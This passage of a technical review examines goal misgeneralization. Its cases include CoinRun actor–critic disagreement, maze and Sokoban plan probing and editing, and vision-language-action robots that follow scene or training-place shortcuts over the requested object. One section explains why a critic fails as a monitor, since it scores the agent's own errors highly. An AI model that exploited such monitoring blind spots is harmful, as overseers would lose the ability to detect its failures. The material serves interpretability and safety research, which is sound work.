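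Treating the critic's highest estimate as a goal is also problematic, because the estimate is a prediction of reward. In an ordinary training layout, an agent beside the coin should leave that position immediately, because the next step earns 10 and ends the episode. Leaving the best-valued position is inconsistent with the critic only if the next step brings no reward and leads somewhere with a lower estimate, as it does at the permeable wall. If the estimate were 9 in front of the wall and 5 behind it, the advantage of stepping through would be about −4, and training would have discouraged the step. But the agent had never been behind a wall in training, so the actor had received no such correction, and the critic's estimate there was an extrapolation. The actor and critic had the same experience but extrapolated from it differently.

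The result is therefore a case of parts of one agent learning different things, rather than a lower level failing to follow a higher one. In a level mismatch, the higher level represents the intended feature and sends subgoals to the lower level, but the critic does neither. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained agents in CoinRun and found signs that the agents' internal state did not represent the coin at all. If that is also true of Langosco and colleagues' agent, no part of it had the right goal.

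### Why the two parts can learn different cues

Langosco and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to different inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learner to one rule when several fit the data. The actor and critic also have different tasks. The actor chooses actions, and in CoinRun moving right is usually correct wherever the level ends. The critic predicts how soon a reward will arrive, and the end wall is a useful landmark for this.

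Garcin and colleagues illustrate the general argument with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To accept or reject a part, the actor needs only information about whether that part is defective. The critic needs the number of parts remaining, because that determines how much reward is still available. If the agent received only the critic's most compact summary, it could not distinguish good parts from bad ones.

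They then compared PPO agents that had separate actor and critic networks with PPO agents that used one shared network, on Procgen, the set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Compared with the shared network, the separate actor network carried 20% less information about which layout the agent was in, while the separate critic network carried 35% more. The actor network also carried 23% more information about which action was taken between two consecutive observations, while the critic network carried 48% less.

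These figures don't apply directly to Langosco and colleagues' agent, which had a shared convolutional network with separate actor and critic outputs. Sharing a network does not remove the conflict between actor and critic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two objectives can push the shared features in different directions. The outputs can also weight the same features differently.

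Even when the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic influences the actor during training, and the effects can last after the actor stops using the critic. Garcin and colleagues found that the separate actor carried 37% more information about value than the shared network, although it was not trained to predict value. Their explanation is that the critic's estimates steer the agent towards experiences that help the critic learn, so the actor sees more observations that contain information about value.

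### Using a critic to check an actor

A critic learns from the same data as the actor, so it can score the actor's mistakes highly. This makes it an unreliable monitor, even though it is convenient because it comes with the agent and scores every situation. Suppose an engineer sets an alarm to sound whenever the CoinRun critic's estimate drops sharply. If the coin lies halfway through the layout and the agent runs past it, the estimate still rises as the agent approaches the end wall, so the alarm does not sound.

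Trinh and Nguyen found a related problem when they let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Performance consistently improved when agents asked for help, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state triggered requests only after the agent had gone wrong.

Comparing the two parts can reveal some errors. AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself, has separate policy and value outputs on one network and uses both to search ahead before it moves. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports positions in which the policy output picked a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. Here the part that chooses was right and the part that evaluates was wrong. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) measures this "policy-value misalignment" as

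$$D_{KL}(\pi_p\,\|\,\pi_v),$$

where $\pi_p$ is the policy output and $\pi_v$ is a policy derived from the value output. If there are two moves and $\pi_p$ gives the first a probability of 0.9 while $\pi_v$ gives it 0.2, the divergence is about 1.15. If both give it 0.9, the divergence is zero, even if that move loses. Disagreement shows that at least one part is wrong, but two parts that learned the same proxy will agree.

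### Cheese-tracking channels in a maze network

Researchers can also look for goals inside the network that chooses the actions. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this with one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During the agent's training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze.

In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose at some square between the cheese and the top-right corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision square mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. Seeing the cheese nearby apparently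 made the agent more likely to pursue it, even when the walk was no shorter.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers visually identified 11 channels whose activations followed the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced their activations with those from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the choice mainly through the cheese's location, though they also carried some other information.

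Mini and colleagues also set one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen square. The agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. They scored each edit by the average probability, per step, of following the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes this score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Because these are per-step averages, they don't measure how often the agent reached the square. An agent with a constant probability of 0.695 per step would follow a 10-step path without error only about 2.6% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour.

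Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more effectively than any edit, so the network must have tracked the cheese in other ways too. Edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

This agent comes closer to a level mismatch than the CoinRun agent does, because it represented the cheese's location and sometimes went to the corner anyway. But a channel that encodes the cheese's location doesn't show that the network had a plan to fetch it. The cheese and the corner may have been competing influences on the agent's actions, with no higher level to choose between them.

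### Reading and editing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban agents, by contrast, an internal plan does drive action. In this puzzle game, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent. The agent's network keeps a grid-shaped memory and updates it three times before each move. It has no built-in planner and learned only from reward.

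For every square, the researchers asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. A linear probe took the 32 activations at one square in one of the network's three layers and computed a score $w_k\cdot g$ for each answer $k$, where $g$ holds the activations and $w_k$ the learned weights for that answer. Each probe therefore had only 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

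A probe can succeed by solving the puzzle itself, so the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation, and it did far worse. Giving a probe the surrounding 3 × 3 patch helped considerably with raw observations but barely with the agent's activations, which suggests that the agent stored its predictions for each square at that square. The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

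To test whether these arrows guided the agent, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the activations at a square:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k.$$

The researchers built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally took the short route. At every step, they added the "never" weights to squares on the short route. They also added the weights for a direction at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

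| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates with random weights had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the comparison is clearest for the agent's route and for the box's route in layer 3. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the edits seem to have changed the plan and not just the next move.

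### From planned route to next action

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) showed that the plan in a similar DRC agent can be read without probes. Of the 96 channels in the agent's memory, 59 stored future movements of the agent or the boxes. When the researchers erased what these "path channels" had carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

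They traced how the plan becomes an action. The box's route shapes the agent's route, and a further set of channels extracts the next move from the agent's route and passes it to the output. Across 10,000 moves, they edited different channels to make the agent take another action. Edits to the next-move channels succeeded 99.7% of the time. Edits to the box-route channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes, a method from the earlier study *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Edits to the agent-route channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits.

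The low figures for the agent's route don't necessarily contradict Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90%, because the two studies used different tests. Bush and colleagues used special puzzles with a clear choice of route, while Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary moves, including box pushes, which the agent-route channels don't influence. Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, so a probe can predict behaviour well and still be of little use for changing it.

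Even in this agent, the plan and the critic seem to rely on different features. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so shorter routes are better. The network extends candidate routes a few squares at a time, and the first to connect a box to a target usually suppresses the others. Shorter routes normally connect first, so connecting first is a proxy for being short. To separate the effects of length and connection order, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes into the agent's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion. The agent chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter one. They think the critic probably counts the squares on the planned route, so its estimate would reflect the route's length even though the network doesn't use length to choose the route.

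The researchers call this difference benign because the agent still delivers the boxes. The test also depended on a memory state that they had written themselves. They present the agent as an existing example of a mesa-optimizer, because it searches among plans using learned preferences that differ from the training reward. Their account doesn't explain why small changes, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes alter which plan it chooses.

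The Sokoban agents fit the idea of a functional hierarchy well because one group of channels holds the plan and another turns it into actions. Neither study trained an agent with a misleading cue and then removed the cue, so the results do not show how such a plan would behave on separated trials.

### Measuring whether plan and action use different features

To demonstrate a level mismatch inside a network, an experimenter would need to show that the plan depends on the intended feature while the action depends on the proxy. In the crate example, the experimenter would decode the target bay from the planner's activations, edit that representation, and separately change which crate stands in bay 3. The results could fall into three patterns:

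| | Decoded plan names the right bay on separated trials | Editing the plan changes the action | Changing the proxy changes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan drives action** | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| **Level mismatch** | Yes | Rarely | Often |
| **Plan itself follows the proxy** | No | Often | Often |

The experimenter can't directly change a proxy such as "the usual place", which never moves. They could instead edit the controller's representation of that place, or compare controllers trained with different usual places.

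The probe needs different training from the Sokoban probes, for which Bush and colleagues labelled each square by what the agent later did. With such labels, a plan that the agent formed and then ignored would look like a mistake by the probe. The experimenter should instead label each trial with the correct bay, and train the probe on trials in which the requested crate and its usual place vary independently, because the probe could otherwise learn the proxy too.

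Editing is necessary because, as *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) explains for robot policies, decoding a signal does not establish that the model uses it. But a model may still use a signal even if an edit fails to change the action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test on a language model that navigated a grid. The researchers replaced its activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere, so that a different move was correct. Replacing activations in any single layer never changed the chosen action in 456 attempts, while replacing them in all layers always did. The model was using the information, but no single layer controlled the choice, so an experimenter who edited only one layer would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored where the goal was.

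## Robot policies that encode the instruction but follow the scene

Researchers can easily make a misleading cue conflict with the requested goal in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which the Sokoban studies did not do. They can keep a training scene unchanged and alter only the written instruction. In recent experiments of this kind, robots nearly always picked up the object they had learned to fetch in that scene, even when a linear probe could identify the requested object from the policy's activations.

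### From instruction to movement

A VLA converts the camera image and the instruction into tokens, small pieces that each have a vector of activations. A vision-language network called the backbone processes the tokens together, so the activations for a word can depend on the image. An action module then uses the backbone's activations to generate movements. Developers usually start from a backbone trained on images and text from the web and fine-tune the policy on robot demonstrations.

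In π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, the action module is a separate network called the action expert. Each of its 18 layers draws on the backbone's tokens, as Grant, Zhao and Wang explain in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). The expert produces 50 actions at a time by flow matching. In training, the algorithm mixes a demonstrated movement $a_1$ with random noise $a_0$,

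$$a_t=(1-t)\,a_0+t\,a_1,$$

and the network learns to predict the direction from noise to movement, $a_1-a_0$. In use, the expert starts from noise and follows its predicted direction in ten small steps. If an action value starts at −0.4 and the demonstrated value is 0.6, the correct prediction is 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 lead from one to the other.

This loss depends only on how well the movement matches the demonstration. If the policy can predict the demonstration from the image alone, ignoring the instruction does not increase the loss.

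### One task per scene

Operators often record demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the consequence with conditional mutual information. For image $v$, instruction $\ell$ and action $a$,

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v).$$

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known. If a scene appears equally often with two instructions, the limit on the right is 1 bit. If one of the two accounts for 95% of the scene's recordings, the limit is about 0.29 bits. If the scene always appears with the same instruction, the limit is zero. This is the same problem the crate robot had, with the whole scene as the proxy and no separated trials in training.

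Lian and colleagues conclude that a model trained on such data cannot learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already supplies. Strictly, the inequality describes the data, so it shows only that training does not push the policy to use the instruction. The policy could still inherit some dependence on the instruction from a pretrained backbone.

One study compared a VLA trained on images alone with the same model trained on images and instructions, to find out how far a policy can get without language. RoboCasa and LIBERO are simulated benchmarks for household and tabletop tasks.

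| Test | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In LIBERO Goal, ten tasks share a scene, so a policy that guessed which task to do would succeed about 10% of the time. In the other three LIBERO sets, each scene has one task.

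The vision-only policies never received instructions, so their scores show that the scene is enough to solve most of these tasks, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. The shortcut also has limits. On two large collections of real-robot recordings, the vision-only model's training loss was 0.13, against 0.08 with language. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although the vision-only loss is about 60% higher. When they tested the vision-only model in a simulator that looked different from the recordings, it almost never succeeded, while the version with language succeeded 55.2% of the time.

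### Asking for a different object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies that had received instructions throughout training: π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict video as well as actions. In each of ten LIBERO Object scenes, six objects lie within reach and one is the usual target. The researchers kept the starting positions of the objects and robot the same and changed only the target named in the instruction, for example replacing "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket".

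Each of the ten objects in the set is the usual target in one scene, so the policies had already learned to fetch the milk and had been trained on the instruction to do so, but in a different scene. Unfamiliar wording therefore would not explain a failure here, whereas the crate controller might fail on "red" only because the word is new.

The researchers recorded which object the robot made a committed attempt to approach or handle, and whether it completed the task with that object. They repeated the experiment with real robots in six scenes.

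| Setting and policy | Approached requested object | Completed task with it | Approached usual object | Completed task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
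| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In simulation, the robots approached the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the policy, and the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. These two objects account for at least 97.8% of each policy's trials, so the robots almost never approached any of the other four. A policy merely confused by the new instruction would probably have spread its attempts more widely. Lack of skill doesn't explain this well either, because the robots usually completed the task with the object they chose. π0.5 even completed it in most of the simulated trials in which it approached the requested object.

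Because the whole scene stayed fixed, the experiment cannot show whether the policies responded to the arrangement of objects, the usual target's appearance or its position. Experiments that move objects can test whether a robot returns to where an object was during training.

### The effect of a meaningless instruction

The policies still made some use of language. Jiang and colleagues also replaced object names with random nouns such as "banana" or "volcano", or replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, then scored the policies on the original task.

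| Instruction | LIBERO Object, range over four policies | LIBERO Goal, range over four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2–100% | 97.0–98.0% |
| Random nouns | 83.4–96.6% | 49.0–81.5% |
| Random sentence | 49.2–87.0% | 4.0–12.0% |

In LIBERO Goal, where the task cannot be identified from the scene, replacing instructions with random sentences reduced success to about the level of guessing. Replacing only the nouns with random ones reduced success less, perhaps because some instructions still contained a clue to the task. The researchers' list of 45 nouns to replace in LIBERO omits "stove", so an instruction to put a bowl on the stove would still name the destination.

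A policy may succeed less often when a random sentence replaces its instruction simply because unfamiliar wording disrupts it, so the drop doesn't show that it understood the original. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary instruction. Changing the object's name in LIBERO Object did not significantly change where the gripper ended up ($p=0.247$ over 220 episodes). They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start the task but does not use it to decide where to go.

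Policies differ greatly in how much they need an instruction. When the instruction was empty on LIBERO Object, success fell from 100% to 96% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 91% to 31.6% for π0.5, and from 89.2% to zero for SmolVLA. On LIBERO Goal, Grant and colleagues found that every policy they tested succeeded at most 12% of the time with an empty instruction. Their general finding is that instructions matter less where the scene makes the task clear, although some policies still fail there without one.

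### Reading intermediate actions

To see whether a changed instruction reaches the action module, Jiang and colleagues used what they call a layerwise action lens. It applies the network's own final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives a rough version of the action that the policy is forming at that point. They compared the result for a changed instruction $q$ with the result for the original one:

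$$D_q^{(s,l)}=\frac{1}{d}\left\lVert \hat a_q^{(s,l)}-\hat a_{orig}^{(s,l)}\right\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $\hat a$ is the set of action values from layer $l$ at step $s$ of refining noise into movement, and $d$ is the number of values.

The researchers took one successful run of each policy on a LIBERO Object task. Each time the policy had chosen a new set of actions, they recalculated those actions with the same images and noise but a different instruction. The robot never executed the recalculated actions. Random sentences generally changed the predictions most, followed by the name of another object in the scene, then the name of an absent object. The differences generally grew towards the later refinement steps. Some growth is expected because each calculation continues from its own partly refined action, so small differences can accumulate.

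The requested name therefore has some influence on the action module, at least in these four runs. But $D$ measures the size of a change, not its direction. If the original prediction is a movement of $(1,0)$, changing it to $(0.8,0.4)$ or $(0.8,-0.4)$ gives $D=0.1$ either way, even if the milk lies on only one side.

### What a probe can establish

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on 60 combinations of scene and requested object from simulation and 36 from the real scenes. For each combination, they averaged the activations over the instruction's tokens. On held-out samples from both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly and the scene nearly as well, both before and after fine-tuning.

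This result rules out one explanation, that fine-tuning erases the object's name from these activations. Otherwise it is weak evidence, because the researchers averaged over tokens that include the name, and the rest of the sentence never changes. A probe can succeed by detecting a word that the network has carried forward, even if the network hasn't located the milk in the image or prepared to fetch it.

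The result for scenes is more informative because all six real scenes share the same six instructions, so the words cannot identify the scene. The backbone must therefore mix information from the image into the instruction's activations.

A control task can help interpret a probe's accuracy. The researcher gives each object name an arbitrary label, such as A for milk and B for butter, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If the probe does as well on these as on the real task, its accuracy shows how easily it can learn word-to-label pairs and is little evidence of how the network organises the objects. Jiang and colleagues cite this method but describe no control task of their own. Their probes would probably predict arbitrary labels well, because the object's name is in the input.

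Grant and colleagues trained probes on an even easier task, classifying the type of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated. The probes were over 99% accurate in every VLA tested. The researchers use this result to dispute another team's hypothesis that fine-tuned policies fail on real robots because their visual processing has drifted. They argue that the probes show intact grounding, so the fault must lie in the action pathway. But distinguishing an empty instruction from a negated one is not a test of whether the policy still recognises objects.

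Even a better probe would show only that the information is present. Testing whether the policy uses it requires editing the activations, as with the Sokoban plans.

### Attention and the organisation of activations

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action module. They added up the vectors $e_{ij}$ that each action token $i$ receives from each source token $j$ through attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from others, and computed

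$$s_{ij}=\frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert_2}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{ij'}\rVert_2}.$$

In π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6–27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. In GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5–23.4% on LIBERO, 13.5% on the real robot and about 12% on RoboTwin 2.0. Images or the robot's own state contributed more.

The instruction can contribute a small share and still have a large effect. It contributed far less to π0.5 on RoboTwin than on LIBERO, yet the policy's success fell by about a third on both RoboTwin's standard setting (from 72.8% to 48.9%) and LIBERO Object (from 98.2% to 64.9%) when it was given random sentences. One word can determine which of two objects the robot grasps, while most of the information needed for the grasp still comes from the image.

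Fine-tuning also changed how π0.5's instruction activations clustered under UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions. Before fine-tuning, they clustered by requested object. Afterwards, those in the middle layers clustered by scene, while those in the first layer still clustered by object and those in the last kept traces of that grouping.

To measure the shift, they described the activations before and after fine-tuning as weighted sums of the same 12 patterns. For each pattern they calculated how much of the variation in its weights the scene explained ($R_S^2$), how much the requested object explained ($R_T^2$), and how much both explained together ($R_{ST}^2$). The unique contributions are

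$$U_{scene}=R_{ST}^2-R_T^2,\qquad U_{target}=R_{ST}^2-R_S^2.$$

If the scene alone explains 50%, the object alone 20%, and both together 65%, the scene's unique contribution is 45% and the object's is 15%. After fine-tuning, the scene's contribution rose and the object's fell for all 12 patterns in every layer analysed from the second onward.

This fits a policy that has come to rely on the scene, but fine-tuning on particular scenes might make those scenes more prominent in any policy. Comparing this policy with a fine-tuned one that does fetch the requested object would show whether the shift is specific to policies that fail.

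### Edits to the activations

Replacing the target's name changes the policy's input, so those trials show that the name has little causal effect on which object the robot chooses in these scenes. The probes, attention shares and maps change nothing inside the network, and Jiang and colleagues say that these methods do not establish the cause of the failure.

Grant and colleagues recorded activations in π0.5's action expert during one task and copied them into the expert during another. The robot's actions then resembled the recorded task more than the current one in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect. The expert's activations can therefore determine π0.5's movement. The corresponding figures were only 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

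A different edit tested the backbone's role. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words and then added back a signal calculated from runs with the real instruction. They tried this on π0.5 in LIBERO Goal, whose scene allows ten tasks:

| Input to π0.5 | Completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler words | 12 of 150 |
| Filler words plus the chosen task's vector | 113 of 150 |
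| Filler words plus a random vector | 6 of 150 |
| Filler words plus another task's vector | 2 of 150 |

The vector was inserted at the third of the backbone's 18 layers. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone pathway.

In a scene with several trained tasks, the instruction's activations therefore select the task as well as holding a decodable name. But the edit supplied a goal where the instruction gave none, and Grant and colleagues note that they did not test it against a competing instruction. The experiment also does not show whether such a vector could redirect a robot in LIBERO Object, where it would have to compete with the scene's single trained task.

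### Training the policy to need the instruction

The most direct remedy is to record several tasks in each scene. This can work, at least for tasks and scenes that appear together in training, since a policy could not reach 97.4% on LIBERO Goal without using language. If six instructions are equally common in a scene, the limit $H(\ell\mid v)$ rises from zero to $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. However, recording six targets per scene takes six times as many demonstrations as recording one, if every combination of target and scene gets the same number.

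Counterfactual instruction labels are meant to have a similar effect without recording everything again. They add instructions for things the robot could have done in a recorded scene but didn't. Each new instruction needs a matching action, because a recording of the robot fetching ketchup would teach the wrong movement if someone relabelled it "milk". Jiang and colleagues cite CAST, a method that adds both instructions and actions to navigation data, but give no figures for its effect.

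Lian and colleagues instead change the training objective, so that existing recordings remain usable. Their method, LangForce, is based on the ratio between the policy's action probability with the instruction and its probability from the image alone:

$$\mathcal L_{LLR}=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid \ell,v)}{p(a\mid v)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this equals $\log\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$, so it is high when the instruction is easier to guess from the image and action together than from the image alone. If the image gives an instruction a probability of 0.5 and the action raises it to 0.9, the log ratio is $\ln 1.8\approx0.59$.

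The implementation adds 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, and passes only their activations to the action module. Because the backbone lets each token draw only on earlier ones, the order of the input controls what the queries contain. In one branch the order is image, queries, instruction, so the queries depend only on the image. In the other it is image, instruction, queries, so they depend on both. The total loss is

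$$\mathcal L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{both}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{image}-\beta\,\mathcal L_{LLR},$$

where the first two terms are the flow-matching losses of the two branches, $\lambda=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$. After training, the policy uses only the branch that includes the instruction.

| Test | Same model without LangForce | With LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four simulated tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
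| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Real robot, one block in a trained colour | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Real robot, one block in a new colour | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Real robot, four vegetables | 71 of 120 | 97 of 120 |

Adding the queries without the new objective brought the SimplerEnv score to 57.5%, so the objective seems to account for most of the gain there. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because the paper's discussion of this comparison gives the full method's score as 63.5% instead of 66.5%. Running two branches adds computation to each training step, but they can share the image processing, and Lian and colleagues describe the extra time as marginal. The method adds no computation when the robot runs.

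These are success rates, which count dropping the carrot the same as choosing the wrong object, so the gains may partly reflect better grasping. A target-replacement test on scenes with one trained task would measure the effect on instruction-following more directly.

The objective may also help less where the problem is worst, when the image alone nearly determines the instruction. Since $\log p(\ell\mid a,v)$ cannot exceed zero, the ratio cannot exceed $-\log p(\ell\mid v)$. An action can add at most 0.69 if the image gives the instruction a probability of 0.5, and at most 0.01 if that probability is 0.99. In practice, the backbone may give the instruction a probability well below 1 even when the data pair each scene with one instruction, which leaves more room for the ratio to increase.

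The implementation also departs from the derivation. It computes the ratio with queries from the image-only branch, which cannot contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The method may therefore help for a different reason, such as training the queries to preserve visual details that matter for language.

### Weak instruction-following or a conflict between levels

Jiang and colleagues call the failure a "representation-to-control grounding gap". A sceptic could call it weak instruction-following. On this view, the policy learned to act on the scene because the instructions added nothing in training, and it contains no plan for the action module to contradict.

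Several findings favour the simpler description. The probes recovered only an object's name, not a plan to fetch it. The shift towards scene-based activations occurred in the instruction's own tokens, so the reliance on the scene may begin before the action module. In one π0.5 example, the researchers changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce. If the backbone links the new name to the old object, then it and the action module follow the same proxy. This is only one example, and attention is an uncertain guide to what a network represents.

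Other findings are easier to explain as a conflict. The requested name changed the intermediate action predictions, so its influence extended beyond the backbone. The robots competently pursued one particular wrong object. The edits in LIBERO Goal also show that a goal signal in the backbone can direct the action module, so it is unclear why the signal has so little effect when the scene has a usual task. But the LIBERO Goal evidence comes from different scenes, and for GR00T from a different version of the model.

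Neither study decoded the policy's estimate of the requested object's position, so neither establishes a mismatch between levels. An experimenter could train a probe to predict that position from activations outside the instruction's tokens, using scenes where names and positions vary independently. If the probe located the milk while the arm reached for the ketchup, the case for a mismatch would be much stronger. Adding the backbone's "milk" vector in the same trial would test whether a stronger goal signal could redirect the arm.

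## How two pathways compete inside one robot policy

The target-replacement experiments did not show whether a policy can locate the object it fails to fetch, or whether this information influences the arm. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated both questions in π0.5. For many objects, they found signs that the policy locates the requested object and that this influences the arm. But the same instruction also steers the arm toward the place where the object stood in training, and this second effect is usually stronger.

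### Moving the object or changing the request

Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs in five LIBERO-Object scenes and recorded which object was nearest the gripper when it first closed. This identifies the object the robot reached for, even if the grasp failed. An object's training place is where it stood in the demonstrations of the robot fetching it. The ten objects in LIBERO-Object share only two training places.

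In one set of trials, the researchers swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. An arm that returns to the training place is following one of two possible proxies. In a scene shortcut, the policy recognises the scene and repeats the usual task. In an instruction shortcut, the object's name triggers a movement to where that object stood in training. Both shortcuts send the arm to the same place in these trials.

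The other set of trials kept the scene the same and changed the request. Suppose the scene's usual target is at A, and the request is for orange juice, which was at B in its own demonstrations but is now at C. A policy using the scene shortcut goes to A, one using the instruction shortcut goes to B, and one that finds the orange juice in the image goes to C. The researchers chose five combinations of scene and request in which A, B and C were different places.

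| Policy | Trials per test | Object moved: closed on it | Object moved: closed at its training place | New request: closed on scene's usual target | New request: closed at requested object's training place | New request: closed on requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
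| π0-FAST | 200 | 0 | 199 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 42 | 121 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

Five of the policies behaved almost identically when the object moved, but they differed when given new requests. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly followed the scene, while π0 and π0-FAST followed the instruction to an outdated place. π0.5 also usually took the instruction shortcut, but it was the only policy that sometimes reached the moved object. Because each test used only five scenes, the counts are better evidence about those scenes than about LIBERO as a whole.

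### Signs that π0.5 locates the object

To find out why π0.5 differed, Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from the tokens of an object's name to the image region showing that object after it had moved. In π0.5, this attention was 6.4 times the average for the whole image, averaged over nine objects. When the instruction named a different object, attention to the same region fell to 1.3 times the image average. In the four other policies they measured, attention from the object's own name was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the image average.

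The three π policies started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention also follows a moved object. The attention of π0.5 still did this after its general robot training, but that of π0 and π0-FAST no longer did. The difference therefore arose before any of them trained on LIBERO.

Attention of this kind suggests that π0.5 can locate the object, but it does not show that the location affects the arm.

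### Cutting one pathway at a time

The instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens by two pathways. In the grounding pathway, image tokens first take information from the instruction. When the instruction asks for milk, the tokens for the part of the image showing the milk can then represent the requested object, and the action tokens take information from those image tokens. In the direct pathway, the action tokens take information from the instruction's tokens.

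Zhang and colleagues cut each route by blocking the relevant attention in every layer, leaving the image and the wording unchanged. They then repeated the trials with moved objects. In two of the five scenes, the swap had put the requested object at the other training place, where the robot might have gone simply because it was trained to go there. They did not count those episodes as reaching the object, so the highest possible count was 120 of the 200 episodes.

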